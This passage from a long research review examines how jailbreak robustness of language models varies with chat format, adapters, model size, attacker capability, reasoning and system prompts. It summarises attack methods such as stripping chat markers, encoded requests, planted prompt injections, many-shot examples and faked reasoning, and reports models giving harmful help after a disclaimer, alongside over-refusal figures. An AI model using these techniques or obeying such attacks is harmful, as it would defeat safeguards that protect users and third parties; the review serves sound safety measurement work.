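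That is the right answer for a developer who uses the model through an API, since the protection now comes with the weights, but it is misleading about where the protection came from. Something similar can happen between releases if a company first patches a problem in its app's system prompt, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and later fixes it in training. Comparing the two releases without their prompts will then show a larger improvement than the app's users would notice.

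### Refusal that depends on the chat format

The markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's contain no safety instructions, yet some models refuse far less often without them. In *ChatBug*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) sent 520 harmful requests to several models, once in each model's usual chat format and once with all the markers removed. A separate safety model judged the answers.

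| Model | Harmful answers, usual format | Harmful answers, no format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 50.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% |

This test wasn't possible on the Claude and Gemini models because their APIs don't let a user remove the format. All of these models are now old, but the result shows how much a model's refusal can depend on the format, which is part of neither its weights nor its instructions.

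Some models resisted harmful requests even when the chat format was wrong. When Jiang and colleagues gave Llama-3 the markers of a different chat model, it produced harmful answers at most 1.5% of the time. Perhaps any recognisable conversation was enough to bring out the assistant's behaviour. But GPT-3.5 did as badly with another model's format as with no format. Training the models against these attacks helped a lot but made them noticeably worse at other tasks.

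The format also matters when someone trains a finished model further. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, trained small chat models to imitate larger ones on harmless tasks, then tested them in the normal chat format. On one set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-2B originally gave harmful answers 16.0% of the time. After training in plain text the rate was 19.2%, and after training in the chat format it was 51.4%. Llama and Qwen models showed the same pattern, mostly with smaller gaps. However, the models also learned more about the tasks when trained in the chat format.

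Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format the small model sees, but their figures for Gemma look to me more like an interaction between the two models' formats. The rate was 16.9% with only the larger model in chat format, 18.3% with only the small one, and 51.4% with both.

Removing the chat format can also remove a system prompt by accident, because some formats include a default one. Qwen 2.5's format includes a prompt that identifies the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. If that model refuses less when a tester sends it raw text, the tester can't tell whether the refusals depended on the format or the system prompt.

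### An adapter moved from one model to another

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) presents a defence that is even harder to classify as part of the model or part of its instructions. An adapter is a small, removable set of extra weights added to a finished model. This one starts from Anthropic's constitution, a document of principles for how its Claude models should behave.

They had Claude Opus 5 turn the principles into about 18,000 synthetic documents. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult problem, and others were stories about an AI character that acts on the principles. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. They produced a second set in nearly the same way from a handbook about careful work, which had no ethical content.

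They then trained one adapter on each set. If *W* is one of the model's large tables of weights, an adapter adds the product *BA* of two much thinner tables, and only *B* and *A* are trained. Both adapters pick up the style of the synthetic documents, but only one picks up the principles, so Lowet and Kurzeja subtract one from the other. The model then runs with

*W* + α(*B*₁*A*₁ − *B*₂*A*₂),

where the first pair comes from the constitution, the second from the handbook, and α sets the strength. For a model with 4 billion weights, the combined adapter has about 426,000, or roughly 0.01% as many.

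The subtraction matters because the handbook adapter by itself made the main test model, Qwen3.5-4B, easier to jailbreak with most of the single-message attacks. Harmless training had similarly weakened the models in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments.

Where the pretrained model was public, Lowet and Kurzeja trained the adapters on it and then attached them, unchanged, to the finished model. The transferred adapters did about as well as ones trained directly on the finished model, even though its weights had changed a great deal since pretraining. The differences were small and inconsistent. Direct training looked better against attacks spread over several turns, especially for Qwen, but it also made Qwen refuse many ordinary coding tasks that it would attempt with the transferred adapter.

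In the notation of the previous section, an adapter changes *m*, because it alters the weights. But an operator could use it more like a system prompt, switching it on for one conversation and off for the next. The operator can also turn α up for a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, which isn't possible with a prompt. The adapter protected Qwen better than a system prompt did against attacks over several turns, but at the usual strength it raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 percentage points.

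Running the same attacks with α set to zero can still measure what the adapter adds to a particular model, though the result may not carry over to the next model. Lowet and Kurzeja suspect that an adapter will add less to a model whose ordinary training already includes more of the same principles, but they haven't tested this.

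## Whether larger models are harder to jailbreak

Larger models are often harder to jailbreak than smaller ones, but on some tasks they do worse. Size seems to help most when a model has also had safety training.

Researchers use "scale" to mean at least three things. The first is the parameter count, the number of weights in a model. The second is general capability, usually measured by scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The third is computing power, which a company can use for safety training or a finished model can use to reason before it answers.

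A model's size, training data and capability often increase together, but not always. The smallest Qwen2.5 model has about as many weights as one of the older Pythia models, but was trained on roughly 60 times as much text. When a company releases a larger model, it is usually more capable too and may have had more safety training, so comparing two releases doesn't separate the effects of these factors. The effect of reasoning effort is easier to isolate because an operator can change it, like a system prompt, without changing the weights.

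### Size without safety training

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of parameter count by itself in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They attacked models of many sizes that had been trained on a task but had no safety training. These were Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Both families are old now, but Pythia suits this question well because every size was trained on the same text.

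Almost all of the tests were classification tasks, in which a model sorts text into one of two categories. In each pretrained model, the researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a category, then trained the model on 20,000 examples. They used six tasks for the Pythia models: spotting spam, telling whether a film review was positive, choosing the more helpful of two conversations with an assistant, choosing the more harmless one, checking whether two passwords matched, and finding the longer of two words. They used only the first four for the Qwen2.5 models.

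Each attack added a short string of text, often nonsense, to the input to make the model choose the wrong category. One attack tried random strings, another used the model's internal calculations to search for better ones, and a third searched without that access. An attack succeeded if the model chose the wrong category, so these tests didn't measure whether the model would give a harmful answer. Howe and colleagues counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a model that was bad at the task wouldn't look easy to attack.

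Larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack that used the model's internal calculations succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in comparing word lengths. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger size appeared to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

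Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of the unaltered emails correctly, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the spam result. Size mattered less overall for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia, perhaps partly because the Qwen2.5 models covered a narrower range of sizes. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set, much of it written by larger models, also played a part.

### What adversarial training adds at each size

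Howe and colleagues then gave the same models adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against itself. In each round they attacked the current version of the model, added 200 of the attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. They strengthened the attack over the rounds because a fixed attack soon stopped working.

Models of every size improved quickly. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds of training, and further training brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that they used more in total. A larger model that started out more robust kept its lead but didn't extend it.

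Size mattered more when the attack at test time differed from the one in training.

| Change between training and testing | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker search method | Most of the protection carries over | The same |
| Attack text moved from the end to nine-tenths of the way through | Slow improvement, and sometimes none after a point | Most of the protection carries over |
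| Attack text moved to the beginning | Little protection | Little protection |
| Training on random strings, testing on a strong search | Attack success falls from above 95% to below 75% | Little improvement |

The second row is the most encouraging for large models, because people who jailbreak chat models keep changing their methods. The last row favors small models. Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models were failing for simple reasons, so just seeing odd text at the end of an input helped them, while the larger models already coped with such text and needed training on better attacks to improve.

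### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from computing power

Attackers can spend more on computing as well, and in these experiments their success rose smoothly as they did. Howe and colleagues modelled the log-odds of success as a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power spent on the attack. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ is that computing power, then

ρ / (1 − ρ) = *c* κ^*a*,

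where *c* and *a* are constants fitted to each model. When success is rare, ρ is nearly equal to *c* κ^*a*. If *a* were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need four times the computing power to double a small success rate, and if it were 0.25, sixteen times. Larger models usually had a smaller *a*, though not for every combination of task, family and attack.

Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker would need to reach a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size they studied, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. So if both sides kept doubling their compute on a model of fixed size, attacks would succeed more often.

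However, larger models helped the defender, because the attacker needed more compute to attack them after a given amount of adversarial training. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. That extrapolates a long way from models with at most 12 billion weights. The comparison is also between the compute for attacking a single input and the compute for training, which the defender does only once for all copies of the model.

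### From categories to refusals

These results apply most directly to the filters around a chat model, since many of those filters are classifiers. They are weaker evidence about the model's own refusals. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a single two-way decision, whereas a successful jailbreak has to produce a long answer that helps someone do harm. The classifiers also had no general training in what to refuse.

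Howe and colleagues also ran one chat test, on Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They added attack strings to harmful questions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether each model had answered. This time, robustness increased steadily with model size. The researchers think this is because the models had been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it. That explanation fits the results on adversarial training, but they couldn't check it because they didn't have versions of the same models without safety training.

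The chat test also covered different questions for different models, because it counted only those a model had refused before the attack. The smallest assistant initially refused about 56% of all the questions and the largest 98%. If small models refuse mostly the blatant questions, which are probably harder to get an answer to, this method makes small models look more resistant than they are, and the real advantage of size could be greater than the measured one.

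The finding that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness seems likely to hold for chat, but it would be a mistake to assume that attackers and defenders gain at the same rates there.

### How capable the attacker is

The evidence above doesn't account for how capable the attacker is. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models with methods that imitate human testers. The current version of the study covers more than 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

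They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The capability gap is the log-odds of the attacker's score minus the log-odds of the target's score, so it is zero when they score the same and negative when the target scores higher. For each target, they then fitted

log-odds of attack success = *k* × gap + *b*.

Here *k* is how strongly the gap matters for that target, and *b* sets how often an equally capable attacker succeeds.

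In an invented example, a target scores 80% on the exam and has *k* = 2 and *b* = 0. An attacker that also scores 80% has a gap of zero and succeeds half the time. An attacker that scores 50% has a gap of −1.39, which gives log-odds of −2.77, or a success rate of about 6%. An attacker that scores 90% succeeds about 84% of the time. The target's weights and system prompt are the same in all three cases.

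A target can therefore look more robust only because the attacker stayed the same. If a laboratory tests each new model with an automated attacker it chose two years ago, the attacker falls further behind in capability with each release, and the attack success rate falls even if the laboratory has done nothing to improve safety. Someone who attacks the newest model with an equally new model could still succeed as often as before. Panfilov and colleagues argue that human testers may likewise become ineffective against future models, and they warn that better open models put systems already in use at greater risk.

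The curve fits fairly well, but not closely enough to predict a particular model's result with much confidence. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is 0.83 across targets with four outliers excluded, and averages about 0.6 for the fits to individual targets. An exam score is also only a rough measure of jailbreaking skill. Success was linked especially to high scores on the exam's social science questions, which suggests that persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge.

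A smaller study also found that the attacker's size matters. In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek (2025) simulated over 6,000 conversations between models with 0.6 to 120 billion weights. Average harm rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's. The correlation was 0.51, so the ratio accounts for about a quarter of the variation in average harm.

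That correlation could come mostly from the attackers, since a ratio goes up when the attacker gets larger even if the target's size makes no difference. Harm scores vary more across attackers (variance 0.18) than across targets (0.10). Some attackers also refused to take part, and those that refused more often produced much less harm, so some of the spread across attackers probably comes from their safety training rather than their skill. Another selection of models could also give quite different figures, which is similar to Lewontin's objection to dividing up variation.

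### Whether a model can be broken, and at what cost

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) broke all 40 of the models it tested, although larger ones usually took more attempts. A test of only whether a model can be broken would rate all 40 the same, even though the effort needed to break them can differ greatly.

Suppose one model gives a harmful answer on 20% of attempts and another on 60%, and that attempts are independent. A tester who makes one attempt per request sees a threefold difference. With ten attempts, the tester breaks the first model 89% of the time and the second almost every time, and with thirty attempts both rates are close to 100%. The average number of attempts needed still differs, at five for the first model and fewer than two for the second.

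Whether a bigger model is "harder" to break can also depend on how effort is measured. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, larger models always took more computing power to attack, because every step of the attack involved running the model. The larger Pythia models also took more steps. But Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number, so attacking a larger one took more computing power mainly because each step did. Someone attacking a commercial chat app wouldn't supply that computing power themselves, and might care more about the number of messages or the hours of work.

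Making a model harder to jailbreak is worthwhile for a company even if no model is unbreakable, because many people would give up on a jailbreak that took a week of expert work. The protection is weaker if one person can share a working jailbreak, since everyone else can then use it with almost no effort.

### Deployed models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its expert testers take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safeguards. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the Institute's Xander Davies says that more capable models tend to be somewhat more robust, but that the differences are not dramatic. By contrast, Davies attributes a 40-fold improvement to companies' targeted investment, for instance in classifiers around the model or in extra training for robustness.

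Davies also points out that robustness varies a lot by subject within the same model. On a narrow set of biological misuse requests, one model took the testers about five hours to jailbreak. A model's size and general capability are the same for every subject, so they can't explain why some subjects are better protected than others. Companies do put more work into the subjects that worry them most.

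It is unclear how much of the 40-fold improvement comes from the model itself, since classifiers are filters outside the model. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The UK government's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that safeguards are improving but that every system tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass.

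*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also found only a weak link between capability and robustness. It reports the results of a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in spring 2025 with the Institute's support. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as databases and online shops. They made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, without knowing which model they were attacking. More than 62,000 attempts got an agent to break its rules.

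Gray Swan then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. With a single attempt, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and most came close to 100% within ten attempts. More capable models tended to be slightly less vulnerable to attacks taken from other models, but there were many exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 was around ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in robustness.

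The competition measured more than refusal. Some agents had to keep patients' records private or sell insulin at a regulated price, and many attacks were prompt injections. The category closest to an ordinary jailbreak was chatting directly with an agent to get it to write prohibited content. These attacks succeeded in 4.8% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for prompt injections.

Tests on agents can also make weak models look safe. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the smallest agent almost never carried out an attacker's planted task, partly because it could hardly carry out any task. When a test doesn't distinguish refusal from inability, robustness can appear to get worse with size simply because larger models can do what the attacker wants.

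Panfilov and colleagues found that attack success fell steeply as the target's capability rose, whereas Gray Swan's results showed only a weak link. One possible reason is that Gray Swan's targets were all leading models, and a correlation tends to be weaker over a narrower range of capability. Gray Swan's attackers were also different. They were people competing for money, who got immediate feedback and could keep trying. Such attackers may be able to jailbreak any of these models, so differences in the models' capability would matter less.

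The competition ended in April 2025, and the Institute's report covers models only up to October 2025, so neither can show whether the weak link between capability and robustness holds for the far more capable commercial models of 2026.

### Reasoning before an answer

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and operators can often choose how much reasoning they do. In principle, this could help against jailbreaks. Ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, while a model that reasons first has a chance to work out what the user wants from a disguised request.

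The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more robust. Howe and colleagues cite *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) as suggesting that more reasoning can reliably improve robustness. But in Gray Swan's tests, switching on reasoning made Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, was no more robust than Google models that don't reason.

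The Claude and o3-mini results are more informative because each compares a single model at different settings. The Gemini models also differed in other ways, so some other weakness could have hidden a benefit from reasoning.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* concludes that extra reasoning doesn't necessarily help unless it specifically targets the vulnerability. A model might plan at length how to complete a purchase without checking whether the customer is allowed to make it. *ShallowDefend*'s method, which trains a model to assess each request before deciding, is one way to direct reasoning at safety. Reasoning can also give attackers something new to exploit. Some of the successful attacks in the competition imitated a model's reasoning so that the model would seem to have already approved the request.

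### Which system prompts the targets had

A larger model might resist more attacks because its safety training works better or because it follows its system prompt better. To tell these apart, we need to know what the system prompt was, and several of these studies don't make that clear.

| Study | System prompt given to the targets |
|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues, classifiers | None reported, but each input included instructions for the task |
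| Howe and colleagues, chat models | Not reported |
| Panfilov and colleagues | The Llama 2 safety prompt, for every target |
| Nathanson and colleagues | Not given in the abstract |
| Xiu and colleagues | Not mentioned in the description of the experiment |
| Gray Swan's competition | A prompt with a role and rules for each scenario |
| *State of Jailbreaks* | Not stated alongside the trend |

The missing information matters especially for Howe and colleagues' chat test, because Qwen2.5's chat format has a default system prompt that may have been included.

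Panfilov and colleagues used the same system prompt for every target model, which makes their comparison fairer. But that prompt contains safety instructions, so their curve reflects each model combined with those instructions. If more capable models follow such instructions more reliably, some of their apparent robustness would disappear when a developer ran them without a system prompt. The prompt matters even more in Gray Swan's scenarios, where an agent's instructions are often its only reason to refuse a sale or a database search.

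## When larger models are easier to manipulate

On some tasks, models get worse as they get larger or are trained with more computing power, which is called inverse scaling. In U-shaped scaling, performance falls up to a certain size and then recovers, while in inverted-U scaling it improves at first and then falls. These names describe performance, so the shapes are upside down on a chart of attack success. For example, if the middle-sized models in a family are the easiest to jailbreak, the family's robustness is U-shaped.

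### A command that only larger models obeyed

The best-known examples of inverse scaling come from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Of 99 submissions, 11 won prizes for tasks on which larger models did worse.

One winning task, Prompt Injection, tests whether a model keeps to its original instructions. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences and not to follow any instructions in them. After several worked examples, the last sentence contains a command to do something else. The correct response is to copy that sentence, including the command.

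McKenzie and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to the correct text. The smallest models did badly because they couldn't even copy the text. Scores improved up to roughly 10²¹ training operations, about a three-hundredth of the computation used to train GPT-3, by which point the models could follow the pattern in the examples. Beyond that, every family of models got worse, apparently because the models had started to follow the planted command.

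The models near the turning point looked the safest only because they couldn't yet follow the command. Just counting how often a model obeyed it would have made the smallest models look safe too, even though they couldn't do the task either. The score depends on probabilities, so a larger model could also score worse by becoming more confident in a wrong answer that smaller models would have given too.

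Most of these were pretrained models, which had not been trained to treat one part of a prompt as more important than another. But training models to follow instructions didn't solve the problem, since the worst scores among the large models came from an OpenAI series and an Anthropic series that had further training based on human ratings. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that as models got better at following instructions, they also became more likely to follow the planted ones.

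In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest model had 540 billion weights and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance on six tasks fell and then rose, forming a U shape, while performance on one improved steadily. Performance on the other four, including Prompt Injection, kept getting worse. Adding one more worked example to the prompt made the Prompt Injection results U-shaped, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest or not much better.

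They suspect, but didn't test, that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, in this case obeying the latest command. Small models would fail at both tasks, middle-sized ones would do the distractor, and large ones would ignore it and do the real task.

### Translation under attack

A similar pattern appeared in a more realistic task. Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, asked models to translate 817 questions between English and other languages. For the attack, they put an instruction before each question to answer it instead of translating it. They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark.

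Without an example in the prompt, the attack succeeded more often against the larger pretrained Llama 2 models than against the smaller ones. With one example of a correct translation, performance either improved as model size increased or dipped slightly and then recovered. For the chat versions, which had instruction training, performance clearly fell and then rose with size.

Neither instruction training nor including an example in the prompt was a reliable remedy. Even with an example, GPT-3 and its instruction-trained version, InstructGPT, did much worse at the largest size when translating English into German or French. Two later models of the same size, from the GPT-3.5 series, reversed the trend. The researchers attribute this to training on code, instruction training or both.

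Counting question marks is also a crude test, since a model that merely repeats the question passes. Llama 2 often did this when translating out of English without an example, so its results without an example are mainly useful for translation into English.

These models are old, and companies have since trained models to give the system prompt priority. But the Llama 2 result still matters for measuring robustness, because one example in the prompt reversed the trend.

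### Whether refusals fall behind capability

Those experiments tested whether models follow the right instructions. A well-known argument predicts inverse scaling in refusals too. It comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken* (a different Wei from the one who tested PaLM), who call the underlying problem "mismatched generalization". In outline, it goes like this:

1. Larger models understand more kinds of input, such as rare languages, codes and unusual formats.
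2. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands.
3. So the range of inputs that a model understands but safety training doesn't cover grows with capability.

There is good evidence that more capable models understand more kinds of input. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. Attacks can also be more effective when the model understands the input better. Sun and Miceli-Barone found that models asked to translate a question were more likely to answer it instead when it was in English, the language that dominated their training data.

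The evidence that safety training covers less than the model understands is also fairly strong. In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to some requests written in a standard text encoding, which it had probably learned to read during pretraining. Wei and colleagues think its safety training probably didn't include such unnatural text. Their attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, some of which used this weakness, succeeded on over 96% of the harmful requests they tried, including all 32 that they took or adapted from the companies' own safety tests. The GPT models had a one-line system prompt with no safety instructions, so the results mainly reflect what the models had learned in training.

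Newer tests also find uneven resistance to jailbreaks. In *aiXamine* (2026), models scored an average of 47 percentage points higher in their best category than in their worst. That fits the idea that models learn to refuse familiar kinds of request, although some categories might contain harder attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that safety training fails to generalize to combinations of attacks that a model resists individually.

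The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Suppose a small model understands 10 kinds of input and reliably refuses harmful requests in 6 of them, which leaves 4 uncovered. A larger model understands 20. If it still reliably refuses in only 6, the number uncovered grows to 14, but if its safety training carries over to 18, the number falls to 2. Wei and colleagues write only that scaling up may make the mismatch worse if developers don't extend safety training to match.

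Safety training can carry over to attacks it didn't include. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained two models on examples of reasoning about safety rules, with no jailbreaks among them, and afterwards 94% to 95% of their answers to jailbreak prompts were safe. Results from these two models don't show whether this kind of training carries over further in larger ones. Adversarial training experiments by Howe and colleagues suggest that it sometimes does, though not for every change in the attack.

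Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, but larger ones aren't always better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models used as external filters, and in two families the smaller filter did better. ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion weights and 54.7% with 9 billion, and Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. All ten filters in one comparison were less accurate on new prompts than on public ones, and the filter with the highest overall accuracy had the largest drop.

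Attack success could peak at middle sizes if safety training lags behind at some sizes and catches up at others. *JailBound* (2026) found that the most vulnerable model in each of three families was mid-sized: Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and Gemma with 12 billion. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) found that larger Llama 3.1 models were less safe when harmful requests were in code. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil and colleagues, 2024) found that filling a long prompt with examples of harmful answers tended to work better on larger models.

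Other recent tests found that larger models are less vulnerable. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found that vulnerability falls steeply with size in the Llama and Qwen families, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that average vulnerability fell from 0.784 at 150 million weights to 0.491 at 1 billion. Results for Llama may conflict partly because the tests used different attacks, since a model can't answer a coded request unless it can read the code. The argument from mismatched generalization is therefore better as an explanation of why some attacks start to succeed at a certain level of capability than as a prediction that larger models are easier to jailbreak overall.

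### Gemma 3 from 1 to 27 billion weights

In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) report inverse scaling in Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models. They had one language model write new harmful requests, based on documented AI incidents and existing collections of attacks, and another judge whether each answer was safe. They also tested the Gemma models on acceptable requests about sensitive subjects and on factual questions.

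| Gemma 3 model | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of acceptable requests | Wrong answers to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 53.6% |
| 4B | 8.6% | 0.4% | 25.8% |
| 12B | 15.6% | 0.4% | 17.3% |
| 27B | 14.5% | 0.3% | 14.4% |

The safety test has 1,768 requests, so chance would usually move each unsafe rate by less than two percentage points. The rise from 1B to 27B is therefore too large to be noise, but the small fall from 12B to 27B could be.

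The requests are short, mostly direct, and much simpler than the jailbreaks that expert testers develop. About half are reworded versions of other requests, and some present the harmful question as fiction or as a hypothetical. Deniz and colleagues don't mention a system prompt for the models they tested, so the trend might not hold in a product whose prompt includes safety instructions.

When the researchers read some of the answers themselves, they noticed that the largest model would add an ethical warning and then give the harmful help in full, which they call "disclaimer-then-compliance". Asked how to pressure a colleague into taking the blame for someone else's mistake, the 27B model began with a strong disclaimer and then gave step-by-step advice, while the 1B model refused. The researchers don't report how often disclaimer-then-compliance happened, so it is hard to know how much of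 the trend it explains.

The pattern doesn't fit the argument about uncovered inputs very well, because most of the requests were in ordinary English, which safety training certainly covers. It looks more like the other weakness Wei and colleagues describe, in which a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe. They argue that scaling up won't fix this, because the conflict is in what the training rewards. But that doesn't explain why the weakness would get worse with size.

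The paper's figures also have some problems. A table comparing two judges gives the 27B model a safety rate of only 13.5% under the same judge that gave it 85.5% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. That table omits the three smaller models, so readers can't use it to check the trend. The percentages for individual kinds of harm imply that the Gemma 3 models were tested on a different mix of requests than the other model families. For example, the cyberattack percentages fit a total of 118 requests for Gemma 3 but 151 for the others.

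That makes comparisons between families less reliable, but it shouldn't affect comparisons between sizes within one family. In Qwen3.5, about 99% of answers were safe at every size from 4 to 122 billion weights. The Gemma 3 result is therefore decent evidence that inverse scaling can happen in a recent family, but only weak evidence that it is common.

### Unwilling or unable

The smallest Gemma 3 model might have given fewer unsafe answers partly because it was less able to help. It got more than half of the factual questions wrong. In another example from *SSP-Bench*, a user wanted to word posts about an eating disorder so that moderators wouldn't remove them. The 27B model listed specific ways to avoid the moderators, while the 1B model offered only general advice about phrasing. The judge rated the smaller model's answer as safe, although the model hadn't refused.

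The 1B model was also somewhat more reluctant in general, refusing more of the acceptable requests. But that can't explain the jump between 4B and 12B, where unsafe answers nearly doubled while over-refusal stayed at 0.4%. Greater ability could explain some of the jump, but the published scores can't show whether it does, because they count refusals and harmless answers together.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured more directly how jailbreaks affect a model's ability. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Nineteen encoded the text in some way. Outside testers had developed most of the 28 against real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

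The questions were harmless, so a lower score should mostly reflect lost ability, although a model could also have refused a prompt that looked suspicious. The researchers calculated the loss as

1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it).

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance (20.4 percentage points) and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% (7.1 points). On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 39.1%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while Opus's fell from 92.4% to 87.3%.

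The Opus figures are for the model at maximum reasoning effort. At its ordinary setting, the average loss is about 11%, calculated from the published accuracies. Extra reasoning therefore accounts for some of the difference from Haiku, but not most of it.

One reason for the difference is that the weaker models often couldn't decode the question. In a sample of transcripts from three of the models, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers. Attacks that didn't use a code lowered the performance of every model above Haiku by less than 10% on average. One attack, designed to get past Anthropic's outside filters, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn companies not to count on jailbreaks making a capable model's answers useless.

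Longer tasks may be different. In a preliminary test on open-ended biology tasks with tools, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of an Opus 4.6 model without safeguards by an average of 40%. The researchers adapted the attacks to this setting rather crudely, so a skilled attacker might lose less performance.

A small model can look robust because it lacks the ability to understand a harmful request. Suppose a tester sends the same harmful requests, all encoded the same way, to a small model and a large one. The small model may produce fewer harmful answers only because it can't decode the requests.

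| Outcome of 100 coded requests | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 30 | 60 |
| Tried to help, but the answer was useless | 56 | 4 |
| Gave useful harmful help | 14 | 36 |

If only useful harmful answers count as successes, the attack succeeds 14% of the time on the small model and 36% on the large one, so the small model looks more robust even though it refused half as often. If every attempt to help counts, useful or not, the rates are 70% and 40%, and the large model looks more robust.

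The rate of useful harmful answers is the share of requests the model tries to answer, multiplied by the share of those attempts that succeed. This is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the small model and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the large one. Only the first share reflects how robustly the model refuses, but the product better measures the harm a model could do now, because a useless answer doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

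Testers need to record refusals separately from failed attempts to tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer. Wei and colleagues (2023) partly did this by labelling each answer as a refusal, on-topic or unclear. The unclear group included cases where the model hadn't understood the request, but they didn't grade whether the on-topic answers were accurate or useful. Later methods do grade quality. Zhu and colleagues cite one by Souly and colleagues (2024) that scores how specific and convincing a jailbroken answer is.

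Another check, used by Zhu and colleagues, is to send harmless questions of similar difficulty through the same jailbreak. If the small model fails those too, its failure on the harmful requests is poor evidence of robustness. The check assumes that a jailbreak damages harmless and harmful answers about equally, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge they didn't test. Testers with access to a helpful-only version of the model can avoid this assumption by sending that version the harmful requests through the same jailbreak.

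The difference matters most when a company upgrades a model. In the invented example, suppose the company replaces the small model with one that tries to answer the same 70 harmful requests but is as capable as the large model. The new model would give useful help with 63 of them, compared with 14 for the small model, even though it refuses just as often.

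## What changes when the system prompt is removed

Removing the system prompt is a better-controlled experiment than replacing the model, because the weights stay the same. They contain the same information about ransomware with or without the prompt, so if the model starts giving more harmful answers, the most likely reason is that it refuses less often.

### Early tests

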